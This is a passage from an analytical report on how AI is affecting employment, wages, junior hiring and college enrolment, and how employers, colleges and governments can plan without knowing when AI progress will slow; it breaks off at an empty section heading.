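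Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations change their habits, rules and legal responsibilities slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

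Electricity is the main precedent for a long delay between a new technology's arrival and its full economic effect. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came around forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. If AI follows the same pattern, a student who graduates in 2030 could spend most of their career in the transition.

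The precedent may not hold, because factories had to buy motors and put up new buildings, while an office can start using AI on the computers it already has. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But that comparison is based on how many people use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long organisations take to rearrange their work around it.

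### Could competition release unused capability quickly?

Nilesh Jasani, who runs the investment firm GenInnov, argues in Asia Times that employers' hesitation will disappear as soon as a competitor uses AI to undercut them. In his example, when AI can do 40% of a financial analyst's tasks, the firm keeps the analyst and calls the AI a helper. At 60%, the analyst mostly reviews AI's work. At 75%, the remaining tasks no longer justify a salary and the firm restructures. Employment figures would show no effect at 40% or 60%, then a sudden drop at 75%.

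Jasani's percentages are invented. Whether such a drop would show up in national figures depends on how much firms differ in when they restructure. Suppose AI can do another five percentage points of analysts' work each year. If every firm restructures when AI can do between 74% and 76% of that work, they all do so within five months. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, the restructuring takes six years. Jasani also concedes that firms need years to connect AI to their data and systems, so the first competitor to undercut the rest must have started that work early.

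Recessions are a better-documented cause of sudden change. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a study of several decades of automation by Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs. He found that employers replace workers mostly when the economy is weak. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never fully recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

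Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In June he put the 9% at 15 million workers over a decade. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In August 2025 Goldman made the same assumption but expected 6 to 7% of workers to be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14%. The number of displaced workers is therefore uncertain even if the productivity forecast is right.

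If Briggs is right about timing, a recession in 2028 could lead employers to replace workers with AI systems that had been available since 2026. A college could easily mistake these job losses for the result of a major new advance in AI, even if progress had slowed by then.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP payroll records, which cover millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to compare people of the same age in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

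The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed occupations. If both groups had started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would have about 89. Exposed occupations would have lost about 11 jobs, and the rest of the gap, about half, would come from growth in the less exposed group.

According to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the gap had been 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is steady or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

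The type of knowledge a job requires also seems to matter. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. If AI is the cause, colleges would have a reason to give students more supervised project work.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and for how strongly higher interest rates affected each occupation. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before people widely used generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

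Comparisons within firms are another weakness. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline after adjusting for firm-wide changes. This adjustment rules out the possibility that exposed young people simply worked for struggling employers. In the August 2026 revision, these estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the details of the method.

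Anthropic has found tentative evidence of slower hiring in the same age group, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Two studies with different data make the pattern more credible, but they don't show how much of it AI caused.

Brynjolfsson nevertheless thinks mass job loss is unlikely. In an August interview with the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted that AI would be enormously more capable by 2030 but unemployment would still be within its historical range. He expects strong demand for experienced workers such as senior programmers. He also warns that employers who stop hiring beginners won't have experienced people later. A college's graduates could therefore face a poor job market even when overall unemployment is low.

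### Hiring and layoffs in autumn 2026

US employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, EconoTimes reports, but they weren't laying off many people. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) found that fewer than 200,000 people a week were filing new claims for unemployment benefit, and that job postings on Indeed had stopped falling after almost four years. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November Goldman expected this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

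*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman analysis that found employers attributed about 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Roughly as many Americans file new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week. The count leaves out people whom employers never hired, and reduced hiring accounts for most of the Stanford gap. It may also include layoffs that employers blamed on AI but made for other reasons.

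In August, Goldman found that AI had slowed hiring, but only in a narrow set of industries. By late October, according to Wilkins's *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (2026), it also saw a link between exposure to AI and unemployment in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that young workers were the worst affected and that new jobs in data centres made up for some of the losses. Goldman thinks the economic boost from AI construction could peak by early 2027, after which the losses might become easier to see.

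Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find work and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. This doesn't contradict the Stanford results, because the Stanford study counts people on employers' payrolls, while this one follows people after a layoff.

Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated that productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most had risen from 2.2% a year to 5% since 2022. Those industries account for only about 15% of jobs. Wilkins, citing the Financial Times, notes that productivity can also rise because a firm cuts staff, so the figure doesn't prove that AI made the remaining workers better.

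### Has AI held down wages instead?

Employers might keep their staff but give them smaller raises. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo looked for this effect in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI by how people use Anthropic's Claude, and compared the change in pay after 2023 in highly exposed occupations with the change in the rest. Real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the highly exposed occupations, and there was no detectable effect on employment.

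If real pay had risen by 5% in the other occupations, it would have fallen by 1.7% in the exposed ones. The study estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. The lowest-paid quarter lost 10.7% and service workers lost 24.3%, while top earners had no significant loss.

The sample is too small to support much confidence. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so the results for individual groups could depend on two or three occupations each. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting, gives several economists' objections. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute points out that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers. Pay would then rise in less exposed occupations, and exposed workers would fall behind even if their own pay didn't change. Technology firms also hired too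 many people after the pandemic, which could have held down later raises.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group, but he does see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He thinks AI may eventually reduce wages more than employment in the United States, because workers there change jobs often and have relatively weak social protection.

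The Apollo and Stanford results appear to conflict. Apollo found lower pay and no loss of jobs, while Stanford found fewer jobs for young people and little change in base pay. Age may explain part of the difference. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them reduces its total employment by only 1.5%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. But age doesn't explain the lower pay Apollo found. Beginners usually earn less than their colleagues, so hiring fewer of them should raise an occupation's average pay.

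Automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as on how exposed the occupation is. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerk over forty years of computerisation. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, which left fewer, more skilled jobs. Employment fell by 32% while pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their work to computers, so more people could do the job, and employment rose by 175% while pay fell by 13%. A college therefore needs to know which parts of software engineering AI will take over, as well as how many.

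### Why employment figures can't reveal a plateau

In this invented example, today's AI could do 30% of the work in an occupation, but employers hand over only 10%. Each year, they hand over a fifth of the work that AI could do at the start of the year but wasn't yet doing. In one future, AI stops improving now, and in the other, it becomes able to do another ten percentage points of the work every year.

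| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI stops improving:** work it could do | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Work employers hand over | 10% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| **AI keeps improving:** work it could do | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Work employers hand over | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

After two years, employers hand over 17% of the work to AI in one future and 19% in the other. Ordinary changes in the economy would hide a difference that small, so you couldn't tell from employment figures alone whether AI had stopped improving. A college would find out sooner from capability curves, despite their flaws.

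AI capabilities have improved rapidly since 2024, in one of the field's fastest periods of progress, yet economy-wide job losses haven't appeared. The unemployment rate would therefore have been a poor guide to how fast AI was improving.

A lot would still change after a plateau. In the first future, AI never improves again, yet employers hand over more than twice as much work to it after four years as they do today. They might do so faster if AI kept getting cheaper. If the price halved every six months, a task that costs $10 today would cost about 4 cents in four years, and many uses that are too expensive now would become worthwhile. Students who enrolled in 2026 could therefore graduate into a very different job market even if the AI systems of 2030 were no more capable than today's.

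## What does a wrong guess cost employers and educators?

Employers who cut staff because they expect too much of AI can often rehire, though not always on the old terms. Mistakes about training take longer to show. A firm that stops hiring beginners may not notice the effect until it runs short of senior staff years later, and a college that shrinks a degree course in 2026 can't make up the shortage of graduates in 2030. Training for work that AI soon takes over is also expensive, mostly for the trainees. In the best-documented cases, planners misjudged what existing AI could do or how demand would respond, not when progress would slow.

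### How much AI could change during a lead time

The table shows how many times longer the time horizon would become over four lead times if it doubled every 3.6 months (the figure Faisal reported), doubled every seven months (METR's original figure), or plateaued immediately.

| Lead time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Immediate plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (a trainee becomes useful) | 10 times | 3 times | no change |
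| 2 years (a trainee's work covers their wages) | 100 times | 11 times | no change |
| 4 years (a degree course) | 10,000 times | 116 times | no change |
| 10 years (a new school curriculum) | 10 billion times | 145,000 times | no change |

If the best AI systems can now finish a 40-hour task, their horizon in 2030 would be about 200 working years, a little over two working years, or still one working week, based on the degree-course row.

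The first two figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. They apply one growth rate to four years, although the rate changed in 2024 and several limits on computing power, data and money could take effect before 2030. Nobody knows how much harder tasks get for AI once they take longer than about 30 hours, so a horizon of 200 years has no clear meaning. A horizon also doesn't translate directly into paid work, as Naam's comparison with company data showed.

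Uncertainty grows quickly with lead time. The two growth rates give horizons that differ by a factor of three after one year and about 90 after four. An employer planning next year's intake can therefore be roughly right with either rate, but a college planning a four-year degree can't.

### Employers who cut jobs too early

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used an AI chatbot to cut customer service costs. In 2025 it began recruiting people for that work again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the cost-cutting had gone too far, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*.

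Ford said in June 2026 that its automated quality systems had not worked as well as expected. Over three years it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to look for faults before parts reached the factory floor. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that many were former employees, but Ford did not dismiss 350 people for AI and then rehire them. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranty and recall costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford still uses AI for quality control and credits it with part of the improvement.

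Both companies overestimated the AI they already had. They could have made the same mistake whether progress was about to slow or speed up. A longer trial alongside existing staff might have prevented it. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies often overlook work outside the job description, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, said that companies don't spend enough time finding out where people add value before automating.

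Nobody knows how common these reversals are. Companies rarely announce them, and the surveys disagree:

- TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.
- Forrester says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. It expects companies to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay, according to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.
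- SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 1,029 workers in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. About 19% of the Americans said that AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

The SHL result is hard to believe as a share of all workers. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 19% would be about 30 million people, over a hundred times the number of layoffs employers have attributed to AI. The headline of Joshua Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026), in Fortune, instead gives the figure as a share of workers whom AI had replaced. That is more plausible, but the figure would then rest on far fewer respondents. Some respondents may also have counted a changed role or a lost contract as replacement.

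Of the workers in SHL's survey whom an employer had asked to return, 51% said they would want a substantial pay rise, 42% written guarantees of job security, and 40% full information about how the employer would use AI in their role. Eight percent would refuse to return. The demand for higher pay conflicts with Forrester's forecast of lower pay, and the outcome probably depends on how hard the workers are to replace. Klarna could recruit customer-service staff from a large pool, while Ford needed people who knew from experience how its parts fail.

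### Employers who train for work that AI takes over

Suppose a trainee costs a firm $30,000 more than their work is worth in the first year, breaks even in the second, and brings in $15,000 more than they cost in every later year. The firm recovers its money at the end of the fourth year. If AI takes over the work after two years, the firm loses $30,000, or $15,000 if this happens after three. The trainee could lose much more, because years spent learning one kind of work may be of little use in the next job.

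Training people for a task that AI is taking over is a harder mistake to document than a hasty layoff. The news covers companies that rehire the staff they laid off, but rarely one that trains twenty people for such a task and then gives them other work. A list of published cases will therefore make caution about AI look wiser than it is. These tasks can decline quickly. Someone who trained at Anthropic in 2024 mainly to write routine code would have had to learn a different job by September 2026, when Claude wrote nearly all of the company's code.

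Surveys of hiring plans don't show which mistake employers are more likely to make. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) describes a report in which most firms planned to keep hiring for entry-level jobs. ResumeTemplates.com, which sells résumé templates, published two surveys of hiring managers in June 2026. *Nearly Half of Hiring Managers Will Train AI Instead of Hiring* (2026) reports that almost half said they would train AI instead of hiring that year's graduates. *1 in 4 Hiring Managers Will Cut Back on Hiring* (2026) reports that only a quarter planned to hire fewer graduates. Both could be true if many managers give AI some junior work while hiring as many graduates as before, but such a large difference within one month suggests that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

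### Why a gap in junior hiring reaches senior posts

A firm can buy software when it needs it, but it can't hire experienced workers if nobody gave them a first job years earlier. Suppose a software firm needs five new senior programmers a year, so it hires ten beginners a year, half of whom stay for six years and become senior. If it hires no beginners in 2027 and 2028, it will have nobody ready for promotion in 2033 or 2034 and will end up ten senior programmers short. Hiring 30 beginners in 2029 wouldn't help until 2035.

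A single firm that is short of experienced workers can recruit them from its competitors. If most firms stopped hiring beginners in the same two years, they would later bid against each other for the same people, which would raise salaries without adding to the supply of experienced workers. Each firm also has a reason to leave training to others, since a competitor can hire away anyone it trains. An industry could therefore train too few beginners even if every manager saw the shortage coming.

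How much the gap hurts employers depends on where AI capability stops. If AI stayed at its present level, firms would probably restart junior hiring soon, and the gap would be short. If AI kept improving until it could do senior work as well, the missing people might hardly matter. Employers would be worst off if AI stopped between these points, able to replace most beginners but still needing experienced people to direct it and catch its mistakes. Even the most pessimistic commentators on jobs expect such a stage. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) notes that these commentators think employers would still need people in the short term to set direction and verify what AI produces, especially in law, medicine and finance.

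Economists disagree about how much AI has already reduced junior hiring. The Stanford payroll study found a widening gap for young workers in exposed occupations, while TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes a study that found no effect on recent graduates so far. Two years without hiring beginners would leave the firm in the example short of senior staff, whether the cause was AI or high interest rates.

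### The cobweb model of training

Educators face a further problem, because students respond to the same news at the same time. When engineers are scarce, starting salaries rise and more students choose engineering. They all graduate about four years later, when there may be more engineers than jobs. Salaries fall, few students enrol, and after another four years engineers are scarce again. Economists call this the cobweb model because the path of wages and the number of engineers on a supply-and-demand diagram looks like a spider's web, as 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains.

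Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, applied the model to the US market for engineers between 1948 and 1972. The best-known source is Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In a very simple version, let w be the gap between the starting salary and its long-run level. Then

w(four years from now) = −r × w(now)

where r combines how strongly students respond to salaries with how far extra graduates push salaries down. Suppose r is 0.8 and salaries are $10,000 above their long-run level. In four years they are $8,000 below it, and in eight years $6,400 above it. The swings die out slowly. If r is greater than 1, each swing is larger than the last.

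In a Virginia Tech thesis, Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. The model closely fit the number of new engineering students, and research and development spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' were among the most important influences. This supports the claim that students react to the current market, but a good fit to past enrolment doesn't show how large the next swing will be.

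Students who look ahead weaken the cycle. If they expect a large class to graduate with them, some choose another subject, and salaries settle sooner. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), temporary visas for immigrants also reduce swings in pay and make the cycles faster, because they let the number of engineers change within about a year.

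AI makes swings in the job market much harder for students to predict. In the textbook cobweb model, employers' demand stays the same and students' own choices cause the swings, so a sensible student can predict them. A student choosing software engineering in 2026 must also guess how much of the work AI will do in 2030. If many students avoid the subject because junior hiring is weak now, employers could face a shortage if AI progress then slows, but even a much smaller class could be too large if progress continues.

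### Computer science enrolment in 2026

US colleges may be going through such a swing now. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how they expanded these departments as the subject became popular, before demand fell. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer-science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a year to 555. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are majoring in the subject, compared with 34 in the year below, MarketWatch reports.

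National figures show the same trend. DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), a Chinese news item, summarises research by Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who studied course enrolment at 1,019 US institutions. In the 2025–26 academic year, enrolment in computer science courses fell by an average of 4.6%, the first fall in about twenty years. The number of undergraduates in computing at four-year colleges fell 8.1%, from about 660,000 to 606,000. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, so students aren't simply avoiding college.

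Light did not show that AI caused the decline. Students may also be reacting to layoffs at technology companies, doubts about the value of a degree, or competition from newer subjects. Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14%. Most of the 2026 graduates would have chosen their subject around 2024, before the latest AI systems existed.

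Students who joined at the peak have the most at stake in the next few years. Those who started in 2024 will graduate in 2028, in a large class and possibly into a market with few junior jobs. The smaller classes behind them will graduate from about 2029. If the cobweb model is the main explanation, pay and hiring for new graduates should then recover. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for beginners, pay and hiring won't recover much even with fewer graduates. A college that adds a hundred places in 2026 is betting on a recovery, and it can fill them only if students expect one too.

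### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that within five years AI would read medical images better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten.

AI did make fast progress on individual tasks. In 2017 a Stanford system called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. A later Swedish trial, MASAI, tested AI in breast-cancer screening on more than 100,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI sorted the images by risk so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers than with the usual method.

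Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that US hospitals were offering a record 1,200 or so training posts and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay had reached about $520,000, some 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by over a third in that decade, so the real increase was closer to 9%. Still, pay did not collapse as one would expect in a dying profession.

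Chicago Booth Review's explanation was that radiologists do much besides reading scans and that an ageing population needs more of them. A Vancouver study that predates current AI methods found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, radiologists would need 18% less time overall for the same number of scans. A 22% rise in the number of scans would then use up the time saved.

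Following Hinton's advice would have been very harmful. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees at the end of 2016, the last of them would have finished in 2021, and the country would have had almost no new radiologists since. Even if hospitals had started again in 2026, the next group would not have finished until 2031. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

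Colleges shouldn't assume that software engineering will follow the same path. Hospitals need a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and no comparable rule protects most programmers. Radiologists were also lucky that demand for their work was strong. Tawil gives the example of hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. If cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it, programmers could fare as well as radiologists. Otherwise, they would fare more like the weavers. Predicting which will happen requires a forecast of demand for software as well as of AI capability.

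### Mathematicians who changed their minds within months

Careers can lose their appeal much faster than colleges can change their courses. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the past couple of months, while 9% said it had risen.

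Other answers help explain the change. About 76% of respondents thought AI would make it harder to get a post that could lead to tenure, and 7% thought it would make it easier. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that most had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only about 8% had decided to. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. Some students said their supervisors told them to ask AI when they brought them questions, which DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes as a breakdown of the apprenticeship through which mathematicians learn. This is an early form of the junior-hiring problem, in a field where the employers are universities.

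The researchers say that their sample doesn't represent all mathematicians. The survey began as a questionnaire within one department and spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. People chose whether to answer, and those worried about AI had more reason to. If 1,000 people saw the survey and nobody who ignored it had become less likely to stay, the true share would be about 19%, not 70%.

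AI may not explain the whole change either, because the question about staying did not mention a cause and American research has had other troubles. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers were planning academic careers amid changes in funding and in policy on international students. The question also measured how people felt about their prospects, and some who doubt their future in the subject will stay. But the answers came before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

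Even with these limits, the survey shows how quickly people can reconsider a career that takes a decade to enter. If many of them leave and AI progress then slows, universities could be short of people who can teach mathematics and understand what AI has proved. Universities can't count on keeping people in reserve to explain AI's proofs, because more than half of the respondents said they would leave if that were the only work left.

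### Are there AI-proof skills?

Many advisers respond to this uncertainty by recommending general skills. Bill Driscoll of the staffing firm Robert Half told Bussewitz that AI can't replicate critical thinking, collaboration, creativity and knowledge of an organisation. Holtom recommended emotional intelligence, ethical decision-making and judgment based on experience.

Direct evidence of these costs is limited. Hiring managers told Robert Half that they had refilled jobs after AI-related cuts because the work needed human oversight, relationship management or quality control. But Robert Half earns money by placing people in jobs, and the managers were describing the AI they had tried, not what AI will be able to do in 2030.

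Research on earlier technologies gives the advice more support. The economist David Deming found that the share of US workers in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. Eric Hanushek and colleagues found that in 11 countries, workers with vocational education got jobs more easily when young than those with general education, but this advantage faded and later reversed, probably because specific skills go out of date. Both studies cover periods in which computers took over mainly routine work. AI can now write, program and argue, so these patterns may not hold.

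AI is also improving at some of the skills thought to be safe, including the kind of judgment METR has begun to test. Physical trades may be safer for now, but if many worried students trained as electricians, the cobweb model would apply to that trade too.

How good the advice is depends on where capability stops:

| Where AI capability stops | What would probably keep its value | Problem with teaching only general skills |
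|---|---|---|
| Near its level in late 2026 | Technical knowledge deep enough to direct AI and find its mistakes | Graduates can't tell whether the work is right |
| AI does nearly all written work and programming reliably but chooses goals poorly | Choosing projects, dealing with clients, taking responsibility, physical work | Many people compete for fewer jobs |
| AI also matches people at judgment | Work for which customers want, or the law requires, a person | Skills alone protect few people |

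Teaching general skills without a subject would be a poor choice in the first case, where AI progress slows soonest. For example, a reviewer who has never written software is unlikely to notice that a program will fail under heavy use. The strongest version of the advice is therefore to keep teaching the subject in depth but change how students practise it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose this for mathematics in *Mathematics of the Future*, with more discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work, and less weight on papers alone. They argue that mathematicians would have to change their teaching even if AI progress stopped today, so this reform doesn't depend on predicting when it will stop.

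A college can also shorten the lead time. If future software engineers, data analysts and electrical engineers took the same courses for two years before choosing a subject, the college could set the number of places in each subject two years before graduation instead of four. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow 100-fold between setting the places and graduation, instead of 10,000-fold. The shared courses might prepare students less well for any of the three jobs, and the college would need teachers and laboratories that it could move between subjects.

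## How can governments plan without knowing when progress will slow?

Governments can plan without knowing when AI progress will slow if they choose policies that work reasonably well on several possible paths and decide in advance what would make them change course. Official planning does only part of this. The OECD and the British government have published scenarios for 2030, but neither says how likely each one is. The US government's ten-year job projections, which many students and colleges use, assume that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace.

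### The OECD's four paths to 2030

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. The table shows three of the scores for 2030, along with the length of software task that AI could complete half the time.

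| Path | Assumed growth of the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Problem solving | Social interaction | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at double its 2025 level | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 48 hours | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | about 576 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over 730 hours | 5 | 5 | 4 |

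The software figures start from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes. The paper gives longer horizons in 24-hour days, so its "24 days" for the continuing path is 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The figures stop at a calendar month, about 730 hours, because Hobbs and colleagues assume that the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that.

The paths also differ in what people would still have to do. If progress stalls, people must write detailed instructions, supply background information and check the results. If it slows, they define tasks clearly and review important decisions. If it continues, they mostly set goals and limits. A college could use these descriptions to decide how much time its students should spend practising each kind of work.

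The software figures were soon out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published the paper in February 2026. That month, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, already three times the level at which the stalling path ends. By November the best systems could finish tasks of about a working week, close to the slowing path's level for mid-2030. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The ability scores may have held up better, because AI has improved especially fast at software.

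Planners can still use the four paths if they restart them from AI's current level. A stall in December 2026 would leave AI able to do software tasks about ten times as long as those in the OECD's stalling path, so a college that prepared for a stall by planning around the AI of 2025 would be planning for a future that is no longer possible.

### Britain's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how capable AI could become and how it could affect jobs. Its five scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

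| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Losses or reduced hiring, mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Some losses, many new jobs, and people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces a large share of office workers |
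| Take-Off | Accelerates | Unemployment above recession levels, and only half of those replaced find new work |

The first two scenarios have the same AI capability but different effects on jobs, and so do the next two. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety concerns limit how much employers let AI do. In Open Frontier, cheap systems that anyone can download spread more widely. So even a government that knew exactly when progress would slow would have to plan for very different job markets.

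The office replaced its first set of scenarios, written in 2023, because AI capability, investment and use had all grown sharply and international politics had changed. According to the new document, the longest software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months, although elsewhere the document still uses METR's older doubling time of seven months.

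Several of the changes matter for labour-market planning. The office used to treat job losses as part of AI adoption, but now scores them separately because AI can be widely used without replacing workers. The "AI Disappoints" scenario became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The office lowered the capability score of another scenario, now called Open Frontier, to show that AI could disrupt jobs even if progress slowed. It also added Augmented Growth, in which AI is very capable but most people keep working, to better balance risks and opportunities.

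In the new British scenarios, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026, even at the lowest capability score. Officials who used only these scenarios would never test a policy against AI that stopped improving now, so it makes sense to add the OECD scenario in which progress stalls, updated to start from today's level of capability.

Departments can narrow the range further when they adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that advanced AI would exist anyway and that what mattered was how the health system used it. Those three scenarios may be sensible for studying the pressures AI could put on hospitals, but they can't show whether a plan to train fewer staff would fail if progress slowed.

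The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) covers what had happened by January. About 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or help with, but only around one in five firms used AI or planned to. Job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, and by 21% in the least exposed. The assessment doesn't conclude that AI caused the difference. Exposed occupations may also be more sensitive to interest rates, and hospitality, where exposure is fairly low, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. The government says the evidence can't yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

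### What US job projections assume

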